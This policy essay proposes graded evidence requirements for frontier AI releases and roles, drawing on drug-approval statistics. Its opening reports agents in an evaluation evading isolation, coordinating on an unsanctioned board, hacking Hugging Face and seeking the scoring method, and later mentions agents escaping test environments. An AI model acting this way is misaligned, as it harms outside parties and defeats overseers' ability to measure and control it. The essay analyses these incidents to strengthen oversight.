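In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the evaluation was scored rather than to steal the answers.

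The incident undermines the scores as well as the security. If agents learn how an evaluation is scored, their results may reflect that knowledge more than the skill evaluators wanted to measure. Benchmark questions that leak into training data cause a similar problem, but in that case the model did not obtain them itself.

It also exposed a gap in relying on release decisions. Most of the process described above is meant to determine whether a model is safe enough to release to the public, but here the harm came from a test and reached a company that had not agreed to take part. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks cover some risks from models used only inside the company, but testing a model's hacking ability is itself risky, and its safety depends on the test environment staying isolated.

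The episode provides evidence about behaviour that ordinary tests don't, because the agents found a real opportunity that nobody had planned for them. But a single incident isn't enough to estimate how often these agents, or another developer's, would do the same.

In September, the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked the government whether AI companies' voluntary commitments were still enough after the break-in. The chair also asked how confident the government was in the companies' testing before release, and what companies had to report about such incidents (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

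### A threshold reached on expectation

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model has crossed a line, even with good access to the evidence. One way to reach the threshold is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to speed it up further. If a company normally triples both the computing power behind its models and the efficiency of its methods each year, the combined yearly gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling that speed means making two years' progress in one, which is a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times rather than 2 × 9 = 18.

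METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress at 1.9 times its earlier rate (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. It had unusual access. Its staff spent over eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

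The threshold of 2 is near the middle of the confidence interval, which extends well above it, so Anthropic could not prove that progress had not yet doubled, nor could a critic prove that it had. The decision therefore depends on who carries the burden of proof, which Anthropic's policy doesn't specify. In a non-inferiority trial, the burden is assigned to the company in advance.

Wording can hide this kind of uncertainty. In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below 2 and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*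 (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed.

On November 10, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the progress it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy allows this, since it covers a doubling that the company either observes or expects. Acting on a forecast is sensible when safeguards take months to build. But outsiders can't check a forecast until later, and a company could also use its forecasts to claim that the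 next threshold is far away.

Readers can't check most of METR's key evidence either, because Anthropic withheld it on the ground that it could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and a table describing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. That is more openness than most companies have offered, but the public still can't judge whether the withheld evidence supports the conclusions.

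A second parliamentary committee, on business and science, asked for the full version. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on December 4 (White 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*), while broadly agreeing with METR's conclusions and accepting that the redactions make its work hard to verify. The committee's chair replied the same day (Byrne 2026, same title), asking for a confidential copy by December 11 and pointing out that commercial secrecy is a reason not to publish evidence but doesn't prevent a company from showing it to Parliament in private. This seems right, since medical regulators routinely read trial data that companies keep from their competitors.

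Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30 that the company had postponed the main training of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Both steps may be wise, but Anthropic cited no test result as the reason for either, so outsiders have no stated result for judging when they should end.

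### What governments require

In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice.

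No published standard of evidence governs frontier model releases. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. A developer therefore can't know which test would satisfy the government, and a researcher can't judge whether 19 days off the market made anyone safer. Under the FDA's much-criticized comparison of new devices with old ones, a company at least knows what it has to show.

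California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. This gives a company's promises some legal force, but the company still chooses what to promise.

The European Union comes closest to naming a standard. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardized, state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make them misbehave. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show compliance, adds that evaluations should be scientifically rigorous and reproducible, and in many cases involve independent outsiders. These rules cover the quality of the evidence, but the code leaves each company to decide how good the results must be by setting and justifying its own criteria for acceptable risk.

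Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission could examine the evidence behind a release but not the experiments that produced it, even if those experiments had harmed someone.

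## Graded evidence requirements for frontier model deployment

The frameworks and laws that now apply to frontier models don't specify which study a developer must run or what result would be good enough. A graded evidence requirement would specify both, and would require stronger evidence as stakes, autonomy or reach increase. The scheme below combines published proposals with new parts, and nobody has tried it as a whole.

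### How much confidence is enough

Suppose a system is either good or bad, and the person deciding puts the probability that it is good at p. Deploying a good system brings a benefit B, deploying a bad one does harm H, and not deploying does neither. The expected gain from deploying is:

pB − (1 − p)H

This is positive when pB is greater than (1 − p)H. Collecting the terms in p gives p(B + H) > H, so deploying makes sense when:

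p > H / (B + H)

If harm and benefit are equal, the threshold is 50%. If the harm is nine times the benefit, it is 90%.

Suppose a hospital is considering a tool that drafts doctors' notes. A good tool would save $300,000 a year in doctors' time, and a bad one would cost $100,000 a year in corrections and mistakes. The hospital should deploy the tool if it is more than 25% confident that the tool is good, because 100/(300 + 100) is 25%. If it is 60% confident, it should go ahead, with an expected gain of $140,000 a year.

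Suppose a state is considering an agent that renews prescriptions for blood thinners without a doctor. A good agent would prevent ten strokes or serious bleeds a year by keeping people on their medicine, and a bad one would cause 90. The threshold for permission is therefore 90% confidence that the agent is good. If officials are only 80% confident, they should expect the agent to prevent eight events and cause 18 each year, so they should refuse permission even though it is probably good.

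Real systems are rarely all good or all bad, and people will disagree about p, B and H, but the rule at least shows which of the three they disagree about. It also shows why a developer shouldn't set the threshold alone. Suppose releasing a safe model brings a benefit of 100, all of it to the developer, and releasing an unsafe one does 900 of harm, of which the developer bears 50. The developer's threshold is 50/150, or 33%, but the threshold that counts everyone's benefits and harms is 900/1,000, or 90%.

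Someone else therefore has to choose the values. Orben and Matias have considered a related threshold, which is how much evidence of a technology's harm is required before anyone tests a remedy. They suggest that panels of affected people, members of the public or expert "science courts" could set this threshold, according to the University of Cambridge.

### When a trial is worth the wait

The rule compares deploying with not deploying, but a third option is to run a trial first. Suppose a trial takes t years and reveals for certain whether the system is good, and the system would otherwise be in use for T years. If B and H are now yearly amounts, waiting is better than deploying at once when:

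T(1 − p)H > tpB + the cost of the trial

The left side is the expected harm that the trial avoids. The right side is the expected benefit lost during the trial, plus its cost.

If the hospital would use the note-drafting tool for two years, a six-month trial would avoid an expected $80,000 of harm. The trial would cost $50,000 to run and give up $90,000 of expected benefit, a total of $140,000. The hospital should start using the tool and monitor it.

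The answer is different for the prescribing agent. Suppose it would be in use for four years and a trial takes one. At 80% confidence the state would otherwise refuse permission, so running the trial would prevent an expected 24 events over the remaining three years. The trial is worthwhile even at 95% confidence, which is above the threshold, because deploying at once would prevent a net 20 events over four years, while waiting would prevent 28.5. Leaving aside the trial's cost, waiting remains better until confidence reaches about 97%. Passing the H/(B + H) threshold therefore does not justify skipping a feasible trial.

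Good monitoring can change this. If the state would detect and remove a bad agent within a month, the harm would last a month instead of four years, and deploying immediately would be better at 95% confidence. But monitoring limits only harm that ends when the system is switched off. A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't recall them.

Real trials are also less conclusive than this one. A trial too small to change anyone's decision isn't worth waiting for at all.

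### The comparison with drug approval

Drug regulators face the same trade-off, but they generally use one statistical standard for every disease. A useless drug should have no more than a 2.5% chance of passing a trial. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) looked for the standard that would do patients the least harm overall, counting the harm from both approving useless drugs and rejecting useful ones.

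An earlier version under the same title, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), gives results for 25 leading causes of death. They rated each disease's severity from 0 to 1, using American data on deaths and disability, and set the harm from a useless drug's side effects at 0.07 per patient. They assumed a new drug has a 50% chance of working and counted the delay from a larger trial as a harm.

| Disease | Severity | Confidence needed, H/(B + H) | Best limit on a useless drug's chance of approval | Best trial size, per group |
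|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 9% | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 12% | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 58% | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The confidence column, which is not in the paper, is calculated using severity as B and 0.07 as H. It matches the weakest trial result that would earn approval under the paper's method. People with pancreatic cancer lose little by trying a useless drug and a great deal by missing a useful one, so weak evidence is enough. For prostate cancer, which already has better treatments, the usual 2.5% is too lax.

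These figures are rough, since they are based on data from 2010 and the assumption that every drug has the same side effects. They also leave out how companies respond to the rules. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) models a company that knows more about its drug than the regulator does. Final trials cost $50 million in the model, and in one version of the rules a useless drug has a 0.5% chance of approval. The company would then profit on average from testing a drug it knows is useless if approval is worth more than $10 billion. The paper concludes that the current rules are too lax for drugs that would earn $100 billion or more.

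Frontier developers also have a lot of money at stake, and they can repeat a test far more cheaply than a drug company can. If an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing a test, it has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten independent attempts. Developers should therefore have to register every attempt in advance and report all the results.

Drugs and AI models also differ in who bears the risk. A patient with pancreatic cancer can choose to take an unproven drug, but someone harmed by another person's misuse of a model never agreed to the risk. The case for accepting weak evidence in desperate situations can therefore apply to medical uses of AI, but not to releasing a model that could help build weapons. A physician's undated essay, *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, points out that drug trials aren't designed to detect deliberate misuse, so AI developers also need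 other methods.

The essay also estimates that 50% to 90% of drug development spending goes to safety and quality, compared with a low single-digit percentage at AI companies. The drug figure includes spending on failed candidates and on testing whether drugs work, so the comparison overstates the difference.

### The five grades

A developer needs permission to release a model, and an organization needs separate permission to give it a particular job. The first depends on what anyone could do with the model, while the second covers only that organization, that job and the safeguards around it. A hospital therefore can't treat a model's release as evidence that the model is fit to prescribe. Conversely, a model too dangerous for general release might still be acceptable in one role with tightly controlled access.

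The grade of a role is a simple sum:

- Start with 1 if people could put right the worst plausible error, or 2 if it could cause death, permanent injury or a similarly irreversible loss.
- Add 1 if the system acts without a person approving each action.
- Add 1 if more than 100,000 people could be exposed before the next full review.

Grade 5 is for any release or role that could contribute to mass deaths, whatever the sum.

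| Grade | Study required | Outcome measured | Who runs it | Result fixed in advance | What would withdraw permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Silent evaluation on the organization's own cases | Errors, as judged by experts | The organization | Confidence interval for serious errors entirely below a limit | Errors above the limit in a monthly sample |
| 2 | Supervised live use, compared with ordinary work | Errors that remain after any human check | The organization, with outside graders | No worse than ordinary work by more than a set margin | Errors above the limit, or checkers who miss too many planted errors |
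| 3 | Randomized trial in the role, at several sites | What happens to the people affected | An independent research group | Harm within a set margin, and a proven benefit | Harm beyond the margin at any site |
| 4 | Grade 3 trial, then expansion in stages with a comparison group | As for grade 3, plus rare serious harms | An independent group that reports to a regulator | As for grade 3, plus an upper bound on serious harms at each stage | A broken bound, which returns the system to the previous stage |
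| 5 | Trials on harmless stand-in tasks, attacks on the safeguards, and an independently reviewed safety case | Added ability to cause harm, and how often safeguards fail | A body that the developer doesn't choose and can't refuse | Upper bounds below set limits, with an unclear result counting as a failure | A successful attack, an escape from a test environment, or a better test that breaks a limit |

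The idea of scaling evidence to risk and autonomy comes partly from the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), which held a workshop on autonomous medical AI in November 2025. PHTI suggests that a review of past cases may be enough for a tool that only assists a clinician. For a tool that starts treatment by itself, it suggests prospective monitoring with "safety floors", which are minimum standards that can change as evidence accumulates. The points, the 100,000 line, the requirement for a randomized trial from grade 3 upwards and most of the withdrawal triggers are new. The numbers are judgements that a regulator might reasonably change.

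The rules for inconclusive results build on tests by Bellibatlu and colleagues, which can also end inconclusively. An organization with such a result could keep collecting data under supervision at the lower grades, but at grade 5 it could not release the model, because the further data might come from a disaster.

Evaluators need to check internal validity at every grade of evidence, because moving up the grades mainly improves external validity. Internal validity is whether a system's results come from its intended design or from something incidental, and external validity is whether they hold outside the test. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) ranks verification methods separately for each. The hip-fracture model that relied on scanner details had a problem with internal validity, and so would an agent that had learned how its evaluation was scored.

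The choice of who runs each study draws on proposals for outside assessment. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, argue that outsiders have fewer conflicts of interest, though they may see less of the data. They tried their method on a document-tagging tool and a system for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts. The tests and interviews gave early signs that the method is usable, but no evidence that systems assessed this way do less harm.

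*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) addresses the access problem by defining four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors typically spend a few weeks testing a model through its ordinary interface and receive a little private information. At the second, they spend months, see unredacted safety cases and interview staff. A grade 5 review would need at least the second level, since a reviewer can't properly judge a safety case whose key evidence is redacted.

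### Three examples

**A model that drafts notes for a doctor** starts with a score of 2 because a missing allergy in a note could kill a patient. The doctor approves every note, so a single hospital's use stays at grade 2. The hospital could randomly assign which clinics get the tool first and have outsiders compare finished notes with recordings of the visits. It should also plant errors in some drafts, using invented patients, to check that doctors read them. The hospital can run this study while following the earlier advice to start using the tool and monitor it. A health service that extended the tool to more than 100,000 patients would need a grade 3 trial that counted outcomes such as medication errors.

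**An agent that prescribes alone** would be grade 2 if it ran a small acne service, because a poor choice of acne cream is usually reversible. It would be grade 3 if it renewed blood thinners, or grade 4 if it did so for more than 100,000 patients. Suppose a non-inferiority trial of blood thinner renewals has a margin of half a percentage point, and 1% of patients have a serious bleed during the trial. The formula used earlier for bowel cancer, with the margin in place of the difference, gives about 6,200 patients per group. Utah's stages resemble the later part of grade 4, but they don't include the randomized trial that would come first.

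**General release of a model with dangerous capabilities** is grade 5. Suppose the regulator's limit is a 50% increase in novices' success at harmless laboratory tasks. The 2025 biology trial, with 153 participants, was too small to show that models stay within that limit. If models did not increase success at all, a similar trial would need roughly 760 people for an 80% chance of showing this. If they multiplied success by 1.4, the trial's best estimate, it would need about 26,000. Even the smaller trial would be a large undertaking, but it would cost little compared with training a frontier model.

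The developer would also have to show that its safeguards hold. According to the physician's essay, the 3/n rule implies that about 3,000 independent attempts without a success would show that fewer than one team in 1,000 can get dangerous help from a model. Tests with amateurs could be cheap, since an online game in which people try to trick a model has attracted more than a million sessions. Testing 3,000 teams that each have $1 million to spend would cost about $3 billion. Even then, if 1,000 such teams existed and all tried, one might succeed. A developer could test fewer well-funded teams and rely more on its safety case, but it would have to admit that its bound was weaker.

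If the model failed, the developer could strengthen the safeguards, remove the dangerous ability or apply to deploy the model in narrower roles. The developer would have to do some of the testing before using the model extensively inside the company, because the attack on Hugging Face happened during an evaluation.

### Models change faster than trials finish

Participants in PHTI's workshop doubted that anyone could run a randomized trial of every model, let alone every version. They are probably right, but an update doesn't have to invalidate all the earlier evidence. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) describes evidence as perishable and argues that organizations should decide how often to recertify a system based on how quickly its evidence goes out of date.

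Officials can use the decision rule to schedule when a system's permission ends without new tests. Suppose a trial leaves them 95% confident in a system, and each update has a 10% chance of making the trial irrelevant, in which case confidence falls to 50%. After one update, confidence is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50%, or 90.5%. After two, it is about 86.5%. The blood-thinner agent, with its 90% threshold, would lose its permission after the second update unless someone ran new tests. The note-drafting tool needs only 25%, so updates alone would never end its permission.

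The new tests can be much smaller than the original trial. An organization could run the old and new versions on the same stored cases and have experts judge only the cases where the versions disagree, without telling the experts which version gave which answer. It could then randomly assign users to either version for a few weeks to see whether they respond differently. Only larger changes, such as giving the system a new job, would require another full trial.

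PHTI describes a more permissive approach, in which a company validates its dose-adjustment method once and later products only have to show that they follow it. That could work for a fixed dosing rule written in ordinary code. It is harder to justify for a language model, because nobody can isolate the method from the rest of the model and check that an update did not change it.

Moving a model to a new hospital also calls for new tests. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a model for predicting severe bleeding after childbirth whose AUROC was only 0.60 on 87,662 deliveries elsewhere. Refitting it to local data raised the AUROC to 0.75.

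*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which compares AI governance with aircraft certification, argues that whoever deploys a system should be responsible for noticing when the evidence for it has expired. The usual practice in AI is to assume a deployment is still valid until something goes wrong. The paper also recommends deciding what evidence will count while writing the rules for a system, instead of gathering evidence after someone questions compliance.

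### A general model has no single use

Role permission applies to one job at a time because no trial can cover everything people do with a chatbot. The physician's essay compares this with drugs, which companies can market only for the patient groups they have tested, even when a drug might help many others. Most jobs given to language models would be grade 1, so the number of expensive trials would be manageable.

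A harder problem is that people will use a released model in roles that nobody approved. Someone can ask a chatbot about chest pain without any organization having applied for permission to use it for medical advice. But the developer can see from its own data that such conversations are common, so it should have to test the most common high-stakes uses as if they were roles that needed approval. The Oxford study of medical scenarios is a good template for these tests because it measured what people decided.

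### Catastrophes are too rare to count

Researchers cannot run a randomized trial of biological attacks on cities, and a long period without disasters is weak evidence of safety. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. Nine successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28% per flight.

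Evaluators can still measure the steps that lead to a catastrophe. They can count how often novices complete harmless versions of each step, how often attackers get past the safeguards and how often agents leave their test environments. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) supports using prediction, modelling and historical experience as evidence, as well as observed harm.

The steps have to be assessed together, because small effects multiply. Suppose an attack has four steps, and a model makes success 1.5 times as likely at each. If the steps are otherwise independent, the whole attack becomes about five times as likely to succeed. Allowing a 50% increase at each step would therefore be far too generous. Assessing steps separately can also overstate the risk, since a model that helps greatly with three steps may make little difference if the fourth remains practically impossible.

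The main weakness of grade 5 is that these calculations depend on the evaluators having thought of the right steps, and more data from the same tests wouldn't fix that. This is a reason to involve independent reviewers and to treat near misses as grounds for withdrawing permission.

### Delay also costs lives

*A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary from the free-market Foundation for Economic Education, argues that the FDA is too cautious because newspapers report on people killed by a bad drug, while the public doesn't see the "invisible graveyard" of those who die waiting for a good one. The commentary cites Montazerhodjat and Lo in support, though their results support both weaker requirements for the deadliest diseases and stricter ones for others, such as prostate cancer and diabetes.

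The decision rule already accounts for delay, since B is the benefit that people lose while they wait. Montazerhodjat and Lo assume that the delay from each additional patient per group reduces a useful drug's total value by 0.004%. A trial with 1,000 patients per group therefore reduces it by 4%, which is often a reasonable loss for avoiding a bad approval.

Organizations can also reduce the delay by introducing a system site by site in random order, as the Saudi sepsis trial did. If a health service can train only a few clinics a month anyway, randomizing the order adds no delay.

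PHTI makes a related argument that AI should be compared with the care patients actually get, which may be none. In the United States, only about one in four people with high blood pressure have it under control. Actual care is the right comparison for estimating B, and it would justify using imperfect tools in places without doctors. But it could leave poor communities with permanently lower standards, so permission granted on this basis should expire when better care becomes available.

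### Whether demanding proof excuses inaction

Evidence requirements can also work against regulation if governments have to prove that AI is dangerous before they can act. During the debate over SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (September 2024) that "highly committal policy" should rest on strong evidence of risk. They warned that major laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good. They also called for research into how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing technology, more transparency from developers and an early-warning system.

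Casper and colleagues reply that waiting for strong evidence can prevent anyone from collecting it. Companies choose what to disclose and have legal reasons not to write down the dangers they find, and some harms are much harder to measure than others. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research for years to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the 2024 statement's 17 signatories had company ties that it didn't list. Those ties are a reason to examine the statement's argument closely, but they don't refute it.

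Casper and colleagues' main proposal is to treat two kinds of regulation differently. Substantive rules limit what developers may do, like a ban on a food ingredient, while process rules govern how they do it, like nutrition labels. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules but see it as a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list 15 goals, including registering models, reporting incidents and having outsiders assess risks. By their assessment in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine, and the United States and Britain one each.

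The decision rule supports this distinction if p is now the probability that a risk is real. Suppose registering models brings a net loss of 1 if the risk is imaginary and a net benefit of 20 if it is real. Registration is then worthwhile if p is above 1/21, or about 5%. If a ban brings a net loss of 50 or a net benefit of 100, the threshold is 33%. Bommasani and colleagues are therefore right that a ban needs stronger evidence, as are Casper and colleagues that weaker evidence can justify a reporting rule.

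Despite their dispute, both groups want transparency and monitoring after release. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) takes a similar middle position, in which institutions act on the best available evidence, state what they don't know and revise their controls as they learn more.

Grade 5 goes beyond a process rule because it can block a release. That power is justified only if H is so large compared with B that the developer should carry the burden of proof, as a drug company does. The argument for collecting evidence is not enough by itself. For a grade 1 role, the same reasoning favours allowing deployment after a modest test. Someone who thinks frontier models can't contribute to mass deaths would reject grade 5 but could still accept the other four grades.

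Regulators also need to consider who supplies their evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines what public commenters cite to American agencies. It distinguishes "issue advocates", who use evidence to narrow the options to the one they favour, from "honest brokers", who use it to widen the range of options. A developer applying for permission to deploy a model is bound to be an advocate, so a regulator that relied on the developer's submission alone would see only part of the evidence.

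Bommasani and colleagues proposed a blueprint that would match possible conditions, such as a specific dangerous ability, to policy responses agreed in advance. People who disagree about where AI is heading could still agree on what to do if a given result appeared. Casper and colleagues found the milestones leading to that blueprint too vague to use. One way to make the blueprint specific would be to fix the study, the limit and the grounds for withdrawal before a model exists, as the grades do.
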